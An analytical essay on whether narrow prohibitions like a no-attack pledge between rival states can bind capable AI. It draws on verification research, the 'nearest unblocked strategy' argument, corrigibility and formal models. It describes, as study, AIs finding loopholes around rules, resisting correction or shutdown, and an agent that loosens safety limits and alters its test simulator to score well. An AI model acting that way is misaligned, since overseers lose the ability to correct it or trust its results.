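# Whether narrow prohibitions can bind a rival state's capable, goal-directed AI

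## What a narrow prohibition between rival states would promise

A narrow prohibition bars one defined kind of action without restricting the goals behind it. Arms control has long relied on such rules. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to give up a class of missile, and inspectors could check missiles without determining what either government wanted in Europe. Under a similar rule for powerful AI, two rival states would each verify a few properties of the other's AI, for example that it will never attack, without examining its objectives.

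The doubt about such rules concerns AI systems that are capable and goal-directed. A goal-directed system chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to produce. It could obey the letter of a rule and still bring about the outcome the rule was meant to prevent, perhaps through economic growth, persuasion or control of infrastructure.

### Why states might settle for one rule

Engineers build a modern AI system by running an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights. The system's behavior comes from these weights, but nobody can find its goal written down in them. Interpretability research tries to translate the weights into concepts that humans can follow, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares it unfavorably with nuclear inspection. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty had radiation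 detectors that told one type of missile from another by its neutron signature, a physical quantity that trained experts on either side could measure. No interpretability method yet produces evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Early theorists of bargaining between AI systems often avoided this problem by assuming that the systems could read each other's source code. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, thinks this assumption fits badly with systems produced by large-scale training. Such systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and possibly more so, since humans share an evolutionary history and adaptations for social life. An AI could rebuild itself to be legible, but this would not fully solve the problem, because it could first change something in its surroundings without the inspectors seeing.

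Fuller access to the rival's laboratories would help somewhat, but states rarely accept the security risks. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the access needed to show compliance also reveals targets to an adversary. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose the workings of his security apparatus. Armies that depend on AI chips will have similar reasons to hide where the chips are. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that one computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once, so a monitor checking only the size of a training run may also learn how fast the host state could mobilize its computing power.

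Even if the technical obstacles fell away, states would have another reason to leave goals out of an agreement. Harack and colleagues study only agreements whose observance or violation would leave evidence, and they exclude agreements solely about intentions because those fail that test even in theory. Governments also change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type shift problem. New officials replace old ones, the same officials revise their aims, and an adversary may expect those aims to turn aggressive as dominance comes within reach. A state that verified its rival's goals this year would therefore learn little about next year's. A new government can also try to remove a narrow rule, but an inspector might catch the removal.

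### What the no-attack pledge covers

The simplest agreement of this sort is the no-attack pledge, in which two states each verify that the other's AI will never carry out or assist a military or cyber attack on them.

The word "assist" means that an AI breaks the pledge if it picks targets for human officers or writes intrusion code that they later use, just as it would by flying the drone. The words "on them" exclude attacks on third countries, including an ally or supplier that one of the parties depends on. The pledge does not limit how capable either AI may become or what it may build, buy, sell, publish or argue, nor does it restrict the AI's reasons for doing these things. It also does not cover human soldiers who attack without any help from AI, who remain subject to whatever law already binds them.

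*Treaty-Following AI* describes the nearest published design, an agent that follows the instructions of its principal (the person or body it acts for) unless they would breach the text of a designated treaty. The article's sample red lines include infiltrating key national data networks, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, pushing a state into preemptive use of force, and support for coups. The red line on coups goes further than the no-attack pledge, since a coup can happen without a foreign army or a network intrusion. One hurdle the article lists for any such treaty is that AI agents might exploit its loopholes, with or without orders from their state.

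Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds humans in every strategically important domain) sketches a related pledge. The United States could write into its models' specifications that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block any attempt to create a new AI without this safeguard. Without the second rule, a government could honor the first in all its existing systems and then train an unrestricted one. Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself this much.

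### How far verification had come by 2026

Inspectors checking a pledge about one kind of action don't have to determine an AI's goals, but they still have more to verify than one might expect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into checking that each state's declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The no-attack pledge requires both checks, so inspectors would have to establish that every declared model has the required disposition and that no hidden data center runs a model without it.

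For this work Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that record physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Developers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technical equipment, and a state could probably get around the chip-based and external devices until research advances much further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on covert violation.

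Harack and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They rated the verifiability of AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" in 2025 and "limited" after the same five years. They also described the verification of AI agents and of systems that use external tools as underexplored. This is a problem for the no-attack pledge, which concerns weapons and agents more than training runs. Baker and colleagues considered only computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, and running a finished model for one cyber operation might take far less.

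The pledge is also a negative claim, which is harder to prove than a positive one. A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, but no comparable demonstration can prove that it has none, or that no team somewhere is training an unrestricted model. Inspectors therefore start from declared sites and objects, search for omissions, and count something finite, such as chips. If they can account for nearly all of a country's chips, few are left for a secret program, unless the country also makes chips in secret. A promise that an AI will "never" do something is also hard to verify because it covers situations in which the AI has not yet been tested.

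How much doubt a government accepts is a political choice. In the 1963 talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, Daley recounts, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The gap mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and because each inspection was also a chance to spy. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley expects a sharper version of this quarrel over AI, in which fear of espionage restricts access, restricted access preserves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access. "We will not prove the negative," Daley writes, and proposes the lesser aim of catching consequential cheating early enough to respond.

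Detecting a breach early enough to respond may also become harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development, a much broader commitment than a promise not to attack. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a party secretly restarts, the faster it reaches the frozen frontier and the less time the other party has to respond. In the worked example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later. Cooperation remains worth its monitoring costs only through month 18.9. Halving those costs extends the date to month 31.8, while doubling them rules out cooperation from the start. Gan presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario, and they depend on assumed national payoffs, so the dates deserve little weight. The mechanism plausibly carries over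 to the no-attack pledge, though, because learning that a rival has removed the rule from its AI is useful only while there is still time to act.

Diplomacy was further behind than the engineering. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold a first meeting by November. The analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to set up a mechanism for notifying each other of dangerous incidents, but not comprehensive governance. Even that would first require each government to make its own companies report such incidents. One of the analysts, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

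### Wrong verification, breach and substitution

The no-attack pledge could fail because inspectors wrongly certify the rival's AI. The model may behave differently outside the tests, or there may be a second, undeclared system.

The prohibition could also fail through a breach, in which the AI does what the rule forbids. A breach can happen even if inspectors examined the system correctly, because its owners may have retrained it afterward.

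In the remaining case, the certificate is true and the attack never comes, but the rival reaches the same end by permitted means. Better sensors can't prevent this substitution because there is no violation to detect. The verification literature mostly leaves this problem to others, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge when they note that one can confirm that a model satisfies a technical rule and still need a separate analysis of whether the rule addresses the policy concern behind it.

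Suppose the verification is accurate and no breach ever occurs. This is a generous assumption given the state of verification just described, but it isolates the question of whether a state that obtains everything the pledge offers is any safer.

The answer depends on the rival's goal. If it wants a somewhat larger share of some export market, substitution is ordinary competition and no one needs a treaty against it. The worry is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Patell and Guest use a later definition by Coates, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Neither definition mentions an attack,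 and such a lead might come equally from conquest or from an economy or technology that no one else can match. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is attainable, but they think a government that merely fears one may be tempted into preventive war.

### An obedient AI and a misaligned one

"The rival" can mean a hostile state whose obedient AI helps it try to dominate its neighbor, or a misaligned AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Delaney points out that a misaligned superintelligence would be no better for the other state than a dominant rival, since it could disempower both countries.

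With an obedient AI, the goals belong to officials, who may keep a treaty because they fear retaliation or the loss of a reputation for keeping their word. These fears may weaken just when they are needed. Patell and Guest note that consequences which look substantial today could look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer and less dependent on others. A promise by the officials alone is therefore hard to believe. *Law-Following AI 3* adds that an AI aligned with its principal's intent has, by default, incentives to break the law, which makes the promise even harder to believe. Building the prohibition into the AI is supposed to solve this, because the system would then refuse its own government's order to attack. But the government still controls training, so it can produce a successor that does not refuse.

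A misaligned AI has not agreed to the prohibition, and threats of retaliation against its home state deter it only to the extent that its own goals depend on that state. The pledge can therefore bind it only through training or physical controls. Its makers cannot vouch for it, since they cannot read its goals either. But they are also among its potential victims, so both governments have an interest in finding out if something is wrong. A government that has begun to doubt its own system may see a rival's inspection as help, when it would otherwise see it as espionage.

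It may also be easier to stop an obedient AI than a misaligned one from replacing a forbidden plan with a similar permitted one. If an obedient AI proposes to get its government's way by buying up a neighbor's power grid, some official has to approve the plan, or at least has set the objective that produced it. The rival can protest to that official, who may recognize that the plan defeats the purpose of the pledge and call it off. A misaligned AI may have no such person between its goal and its plan. If the pledge rules out attack, the AI moves on to the permitted plan most like the forbidden one, its nearest unblocked strategy, and its own government may notice as late as the rival does.

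## The argument that a blocked plan is replaced by its nearest substitute

The idea of a nearest unblocked strategy comes from work on how programmers might correct a single AI. Its usual statement is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He describes programmers who notice their system planning something bad and add a penalty for that plan. Suppose the system ranks plan X highest, and the penalty covers everything the programmers think of as X. The highest-ranked plan may then be X′, the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty. X ranked first because it served the system's goal well, and X′ probably serves the goal for much the same reasons.

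### Happiness with a list of exceptions

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers succeed in giving an AI the goal of human happiness, measured as a state of the brain. At first it tells jokes, organizes files and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers add computing power. The AI then understands the world better and can conceive of a plan to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any event in which the AI administers heroin to humans. Several more rounds of this follow.

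| The AI's next plan | The programmers' patch |
| --- | --- |
| Give people cocaine instead | Penalties for cocaine, marijuana and the rest of the current schedule of prohibited drugs |
| Research a new happiness drug that is on no list | A penalty for forcibly giving humans any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | The same penalty for machines in general |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | A penalty for involuntary drugging by anyone, with room left for the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
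| Run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily | A penalty for AIs that persuade humans to use drugs |
| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | None, because the programmers can no longer edit the AI against its will |

An AI with preferences U₁ has a best plan, X₁. The programmers dislike X₁ and add a penalty, which gives the AI new preferences, U₂. Under U₂ the AI settles on a plan that looks acceptable. Later it becomes able to conceive and carry out more plans, and its best plan under U₂ becomes X₂, which differs from X₁ just enough to escape the penalty. The underlying goal never changes. Each penalty works for the plans available when the programmers add it, but fails when the AI becomes able to think of others.

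After the patch on persuasion the AI goes back to the landladies, but, as in the other quiet spells between rounds, the programmers can't tell from outside whether they have corrected it or it just hasn't thought of its next plan yet. Yudkowsky also assumes, in the programmers' favor, that they see the bad plans early and can still edit the AI until the last round. He grants that the story could end safely if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never deceived them, but he would not want to rely on that.

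### The same steps under a no-attack pledge

Suppose a state's AI is trying to make its government dominant over a neighbor, and the best plan it can find is a cyberattack followed by an invasion. The two states agree to the no-attack pledge, and inspectors verify it. The AI next considers arming a militia to attack the neighbor, but that would break the pledge, since "assist" covers help to other attackers. The AI could instead subsidize the country that shelters the militia, or sell general-purpose drones to anyone who pays. The neighbor protests, and the two governments add a ban on support for countries that harbor armed groups. The AI then uses front companies to buy the firms that supply the neighbor's transformers, port cranes and medicines, so that threatening to withhold spare parts gives it some of the leverage that a threat of bombing would have. The neighbor obtains a cap on foreign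 ownership. The AI then backs candidates in the neighbor's next election who would repeal the cap.

Programmers can patch their own AI whenever they like, but a treaty changes only when both parties consent, and a party that benefits from a gap has a reason to refuse. Each patch also requires governments to give up more than the last. A government can renounce surprise attack without giving up anything it would admit to wanting. A cap on foreign ownership restricts trade that benefits both sides, and a ban on political influence could restrict broadcasters and diplomats.

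However, the happiness example has unusually good substitutes. The patch on heroin achieves little because cocaine serves the AI's purpose almost as well. Buying up suppliers may be a much worse route to dominance than conquest, because it is slow, fairly visible, and reversible by a government willing to nationalize the firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival values conquest at 100, control of suppliers at 90 and ordinary trade at 30. The pledge then lowers the value of the rival's best option by 10 points if the purchases would work and by 70 if only trade is left. Yudkowsky's reasoning gives grounds to expect that the search will move to the next-best plan, but it doesn't show how good that plan will be. The size of the drop depends on how much growth, influence and infrastructure can achieve in place of force.

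### Whether the conditions hold for a state's AI

Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur under these conditions:

- The AI chooses plans by their consequences, or runs some other search that can come upon a similar plan when its first choice is blocked.
- The domain is rich, so that nobody can be sure of having described every relevant plan near the forbidden one.
- The humans cannot specify exactly what they value in that domain.

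If the rival's AI is obedient, it hardly matters whether the AI itself searches for plans, because the officials who use it can do the searching. Yudkowsky observes that when the law bans a profitable practice, people who expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law very often switch to a similar practice that is barely legal. A ministry that has promised not to attack could repeatedly ask even a passive question-answering system for the next-best way to get what it wants.

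For the argument to apply to a misaligned AI, the AI itself has to search for a substitute. *Just Do It!?* (2025) offers some evidence that current systems keep pursuing goals when they should stop. It tested nine frontier models as computer-use agents on 90 tasks and found consistently high rates of pursuing a goal regardless of whether it was feasible or safe. Smaller models looked safer only because they were less capable, and prompts that asked the models to consider the context or reflect helped only a little. But a system can carry out an instruction blindly without looking for a way around a rule, so these results are only loosely relevant to the condition.

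Inspectors would also struggle to certify that a system has no such goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes cases in which goals cannot be inferred from behavior. In one, a mouse ends up at a black hole whichever way it runs, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves exactly like one that runs at random. Similarly, a rival's AI that enlarges its country's economy because officials asked for prosperity may act for years just like one that is building the means to dominate.

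The richness of the domain is easier to judge. Yudkowsky contrasts the real world with tic-tac-toe, where a player who refuses the center can check every other square and confirm that none of them works almost like the center. The possible actions in relations between states can't all be listed and checked this way. But the relevant range is the set of actions open to the particular AI. D'Alessandro, a philosopher who works on rule-following AI, agrees that powerful systems would be prone to unpredictable rules-lawyering, but he thinks that a weak agent with few available actions avoids many of the risks. A system that can only steer missile interceptors might be such an agent. A state that hopes to gain economically from its AI will connect it to markets, laboratories and ministries, and the no-attack pledge does not prevent this.

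Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a program can recognize without error which final positions are won, so its makers don't need an endless series of patches to tell it what good play is. Nobody can write an equally exact test for happiness. Yudkowsky compares it to the word "poisonous", which is simple for a person to use even though the set of molecules it describes has an extremely complicated boundary.

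The neighbor of a hostile state needs less than the programmers in the happiness example do. It needs the rival's AI only to leave it independent, not to share its values. But independence has no agreed boundary, and two governments can easily disagree about whether buying a port is commerce or coercion. The programmers would also gladly write down the exact definition if they knew it, while hostile officials may understand what a pledge is for and still decline to build that purpose into their AI, because they want the outcome it rules out. The third condition could therefore fail because somebody finds a good definition, and the neighbor would still not be safe.

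### Christiano's reply

In the comments under the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano found the concern basically sensible, but he read it as a reductio of particular approaches to building AI, such as giving a system an explicit and directly defined goal. He thought a design that maximizes X while ruling out some bad solutions with an improvised penalty was "totally doomed" for many other reasons too, and unlikely to be built. He thought people who want to maximize something they cannot define explicitly have to build a system that does not maximize an explicitly defined target. He also suggested that researchers who dismiss the problem may only mean that sophisticated AI systems won't be agents with explicitly represented goals.

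Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced agents would be consequentialists, or would maximize anything over a rich space. He thought they would. He took Christiano to think otherwise because of approval agents, a proposed design in which the AI does what its overseer would approve of most. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would turn out to maximize too, once somebody spelled out the architecture in more detail. He also promised to edit the article to clarify that the problem arises from consequentialism or bounded maximizing in a rich domain where nobody can precisely encode the values.

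Christiano was closer to right about the form AI systems would take, since developers of large language models do not write down a goal and subtract penalties from it. But his reply is less reassuring about treaties. A no-attack pledge leaves the rival's AI with whatever goal it has and adds one exception, which is roughly the structure Christiano thought no reasonable designer would choose. States might choose it knowingly, because the exception is the only part they have some hope of checking.

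### Restatements without a penalty term

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a version of the argument that does not depend on explicit goals in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence. The section *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* defines a corrigible AI as one that reliably cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. Solving hard real-world problems, they write, means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and a programmer's guardrail is one more obstacle. They expect the kind of thinking that finds a clever technical solution to find ways past the guardrail too. If they are right, a state cannot easily train its AI to stop finding loopholes while keeping the ingenuity it wanted the AI for.

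The supplement also has an example of repeated patching, in this case of the AI's goal itself. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints it, describes an AI that should follow instructions until someone presses a button and then shut down. While the AI still wants to follow instructions, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. So the programmer combines the two goals. The AI is scored on following instructions if nobody has pressed the button and on shutting down if somebody has. Now it has a reason to cause or prevent the press, whichever promises the higher score. The programmer rescales the two scores to make them equal. This works until the AI suffers a setback, which lowers its expected score for following instructions below its score for shutting down. Yudkowsky and Soares report that workshops with mathematicians produced no really good solution, though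 they say the field has put little effort into the problem compared with string theory.

The evidence for this argument is contested. A reader commenting on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objects that experiments said to confirm old predictions have often looked different on closer inspection. When Palisade Research reported that AI models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda investigated and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. A confused model that breaks a rule is still a problem for inspectors, but its behavior is weak evidence about whether models deliberately search for substitutes.

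The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes much of the book's pessimism but shares this worry. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he hopes for AI systems that reject certain actions because of what the actions are. A person with a firm rule against lying asks whether a statement would be a lie, rather than calculating how to minimize the number of lies in the world. The rule filters out some plans, and the person chooses among the rest on other grounds. He compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which neural networks do fairly well even though they don't see cats quite as humans do. Producing the most catlike image possible would require a much more exact concept of a cat. By this reasoning, an AI whose notion of "attack" differs slightly from the treaty's might still refuse every real attack that its government orders.

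That is a reason for some optimism about breach, but Carlsmith concedes a good deal on substitution. An AI that is sincerely motivated not to lie may find a way to take over the world without lying in the relevant sense, and its other goals will put pressure on the boundaries of what counts as lying. He thinks the concern is most serious when an AI has so many routes to power that many remain after a rule closes some. In that case, he notes, the argument applies even to an AI that lives up to human moral ideals perfectly, since it would look for a virtuous way to take over. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, because people can still close off many of their routes by controlling their environment.

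A change in the AI's concepts could also open a gap. Carlsmith imagines an AI that learned the meaning of "lying" in terms resembling Newtonian physics and later comes to think in terms resembling quantum mechanics, so that the old prohibition no longer applies in the same way. "Attack" may be just as vulnerable. A definition written around missiles and network intrusions could fail to cover new ways to coerce that a state's AI invents, if they resemble neither.

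The word "never" in the no-attack pledge creates another difficulty. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea for AI, because a system that gives infinite weight to one rule may become obsessed with reducing the chance that any of its actions violates it. Under the pledge, such an AI might refuse to forecast the weather because an air force could use the forecast. He would give each rule a finite weight, large enough to outweigh the attractions of power without making the AI useless. But a large enough prize could then outweigh the rule, and a decisive strategic advantage is about as large a prize as a state could offer. Developers would also have to choose the weight without a realistic test. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the basic problem as getting an AI to reject catastrophically dangerous options without being able to test it safely on them.

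Carlsmith's hopes depend on AI systems that follow instructions safely, including instructions not to seize power. Such systems would help two governments that both fear a misaligned AI. They would do little for a state with a hostile neighbor whose AI may be entirely corrigible and following an instruction to dominate.

### Learning the purpose of the patches

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI could learn from the pattern of patches to its rules. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner adds blue to the rule, then red, then mauve-turquoise. Armstrong would have the robot infer the general rule behind these patches, that it shouldn't break vases. He hoped an AI could also learn from more varied rules. For example, it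 might infer that it should not imprison small children from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people. He left open whether any set of examples would be deep enough, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

Readers disagreed about how hard this is. One pointed out that a boy whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase does not think he may break the others. Another thought that generalization helps only when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", but if people reward the AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards is that they come from button presses, which is the wrong lesson. A third recalled that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which played a naval wargame, several times found a nearby strategy after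 the rules changed. Armstrong later replied under the post that he no longer really agreed with it, but he gave no reasons there.

To follow the purpose of the no-attack pledge, an AI would have to infer from bans on attack, proxies, supplier purchases and election interference that it should not bring the neighbor under its government's control. Modern language models could probably draw that inference if asked. But the rival's developers decide what its AI learns from the treaty, and a hostile government has a strong incentive to train it to follow only the wording. Inspectors would also have to check whether the AI had adopted the treaty's purpose as a goal, which comes close to the examination of goals that a narrow prohibition is meant to avoid.

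### Permitted lists and better alternatives

Yudkowsky prefers AI systems that work within conservative categories of approved strategies. If the AI thinks of a new plan, a list of prohibitions stops it only if somebody foresaw the plan, whereas a list of permissions blocks it until somebody approves it. An omission from the permitted list therefore usually results in a missed benefit, and the list can be corrected later.

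States could plausibly accept such a list for an AI with one job, such as a system in an early-warning network that may only track and report aircraft. They would have strong reasons to refuse such a list for an AI that runs much of a national economy, because much of its value lies in finding plans nobody had thought of. The rival's inspectors would also have to review industrial plans one by one, which would give them opportunities for espionage. And any list that lets an economy function will include trade, investment, research and advertising. An AI much better than its competitors at all four could make its country dominant using only listed actions.

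Another approach is to make staying within the pledge's purpose more attractive. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), describes an AI as going rogue, or seeking power in ways its makers did not intend, when its best rogue option beats its best cooperative one. People can therefore remove rogue options or improve the cooperative one. Removing them is difficult when the AI has what he calls superhuman strategies, plans that humans could not have devised or cannot recognize as dangerous while they are under way. Diplomats listing prohibitions for a very capable AI would face the same problem.

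With a rival state, improving the cooperative option would mean offering benefits, such as market access or shared technology, that continue only while that state refrains from trying to dominate. Carlsmith points out that a reward must improve the cooperative option more than the rogue one, and he suggests making it depend on cooperation that people can verify. This is difficult between states, because it is much harder to verify that a rival isn't pursuing a substitute plan than that it isn't attacking, and the market access that rewards the rival also lets it buy its neighbor's suppliers. Carlsmith also expects rewards to make little difference to an AI that is already too dominant, and he thinks it is hardest to judge how large they must be when the AI's ambitions are long-term and insatiable. A state that wants security and prosperity might accept such a bargain, but one seeking permanent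 supremacy would probably value it far more than anything it could feasibly be offered.

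## What formal models prove about incomplete lists of prohibitions

How much a prohibition achieves depends on the value of the plans it leaves open. Let p be any plan the rival could carry out, and let u(p) measure how far that plan would take it toward dominance over its neighbor, on a scale where conquest scores 100. Let F be the set of plans that the agreed rules forbid. The rival's best remaining plan is then worth

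V(F) = max u(p), over all plans p outside F.

A list of prohibitions bounds the rival only if V(F) stays below a level the neighbor can tolerate. V(F) measures only dominance, because a rival that merely grows richer may not harm its neighbor.

Adding a ban can never raise V(F), the score of the best plan still available to the AI, and lowers it only if the ban removes every plan that currently scores highest. If the list does not change while the rival's AI becomes able to carry out more plans, V(F) stays the same or rises. Negotiators will tend to underestimate V(F), since they can compare only the plans they have thought of.

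### One ban in two cases

Suppose the rival has four routes to dominance: attack, economic growth, influence over the neighbor's politics, and control of the neighbor's infrastructure. The table uses invented numbers.

| Route | Value while attack is allowed | After the ban, if the other routes work without force | After the ban, if the other routes need force behind them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
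| Attack | 100 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Growth | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Influence | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| Infrastructure | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| V(F) | 100 | 80 | 30 |

If the other routes work without force, the ban lowers the rival's score by 20 points, and a neighbor that can tolerate a score of 40 would have to close all four routes. If the other routes work only when backed by force, the same ban lowers the score by 70 points and is enough by itself. A route could depend on force in this way if, for example, a foreign owner of the neighbor's power grid has leverage mainly because the neighbor fears what would follow if it nationalized the grid.

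Economists call two activities substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when each is worth more alongside the other. The no-attack pledge works well if the other routes complement force and poorly if they substitute for it. Growth models and records of influence offer evidence about which is closer to the truth.

The second case is less reassuring than it looks, because the rival can combine routes, for example by using the proceeds of growth to pay for influence. If the three remaining values added up, the rival would still reach 75, and the ban would lower its value by 25 points instead of 70. The pledge also covers only attacks that an AI carries out or assists, so the rival keeps its ordinary army. It could therefore still back the other routes with some force, and their values would probably lie between those in the two columns.

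### Where the effort goes when one task closes

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how substitutes and complements affect a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can measure some tasks, with error, and pays a wage that rises in proportion to the measurements. In one of their examples, a school can test pupils' basic skills but can't measure how well a teacher develops higher-order thinking. Paying for test scores may lead the teacher to neglect whatever the test misses. If the scores are accurate, the best rate of pay for them is

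α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on the tested and the untested task. C₂₂ is how quickly the untested task gets harder for the teacher as she does more of it. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as she puts more effort into the other, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1, the best rate is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5. Measurement error and the teacher's dislike of risk lower the rate.

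The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ also gives the size of the displacement. If nothing else about her pay changes, a teacher who does one unit less of the tested task does C₁₂/C₂₂ units more of the other. With the numbers above, that is half a unit more if the tasks are substitutes and half a unit less if they are complements. A ban on attack would have a similar effect on a state's other routes, so negotiators would want to know the sign and rough size of this ratio before deciding how useful a ban would be.

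Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why an employer may ban an activity outright. An office can enforce a ban on personal telephone calls more easily than a rule that limits them to 2% of working hours. Verifying that an AI never attacks may likewise be easier than verifying that it attacks only a little. In this part of their model, a worker divides her time between the employer's task, which pays a constant commission, and several private activities, each with diminishing returns. She pursues each private activity until its return falls to the level of the commission. If the employer bans one of them, she has no reason to do more of the others, so she spends all the freed time on the employer's task.

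That result is the most favorable to narrow bans in this literature, and it depends on the commission. Without a paid task to take up the time a ban frees, the worker would spend some of it on the private activities that are still allowed. Between states, the equivalent of the commission is cooperation that keeps rewarding the rival for each additional unit of effort. The model also implies that an employer should set a low commission when it measures performance badly, and should ban more activities when the commission is low. A government that has little to offer its rival, or cannot tell whether the rival is cooperating, would therefore want a longer list of prohibitions.

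The comparison has limits. An employer has authority over the job and can write the list alone, while a rival state must agree to every entry. The worker's private activities only take up her time, whereas the rival's other routes may harm the neighbor directly. A worker has limited attention, but a state that can run more copies of its AI may be able to pursue every route at once, so prohibiting one would free little effort for the others.

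### What happens to interests the rules omit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when an incomplete instruction becomes harmful. In its model, a person wants more of each of L features of the world, such as health, leisure and income, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of these features (J < L), and the robot keeps acting to increase that objective.

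If the robot's improvements settle at a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise a feature it was told about.

In one model, a platform recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can sum to at most 100. The best outcome is a score of 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, and no score can fall below zero, it will raise those two to about 7.1 each and push the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

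The main theorem concerns features that can fall much further. Roughly, it applies when moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Then a robot pursuing any fixed objective that omits a feature will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level, provided the omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds however the robot searches. One sufficient condition is that returns diminish and the resources required never become negligible.

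For a neighboring state, the features might be its territory, its industry, its elections and control of its grid. The no-attack pledge protects the territory but leaves the rival's AI free to change the others whenever that is useful. The reasoning about freed resources applies wherever the two states compete for the same thing. The theorem understates the risk in one respect, because the robot lowers omitted features only when this frees something it can use. A rival seeking dominance may want to weaken the neighbor's industry even when that frees nothing it can use.

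In other respects the theorem is too pessimistic. Trade can make both states richer, so the rival's growth need not make the neighbor poorer. The person in the basic model cannot respond, whereas a neighbor can nationalize a port or find other suppliers. The theorem also describes where optimization leads in the long run, not how soon it gets there. It does not apply to an omitted interest that cannot fall very far, perhaps because an ally guarantees it.

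Two changes to the model remove the harm. The first is to have the robot hold every omitted feature at its starting level, so that any improvement on its objective is a real improvement for the person. A treaty could imitate this by requiring the rival to leave all of the neighbor's other interests as they were, but that would be a very broad commitment. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it always names the features the person currently cares about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the robot may waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Treaty amendments are slow, and the neighbor cannot switch off the rival's AI.

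### How long a complete list would be

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a safe objective would have to contain. They compare a system that pursues an arbitrary goal very competently with an untrained system that achieves nothing. Under their assumptions, the competent system does far more damage, and they define a catastrophe as any outcome below a threshold set between the two systems' outcomes. Their example is an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and scores well by reporting few outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code. Its designers could patch either fault after finding it, but there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance.

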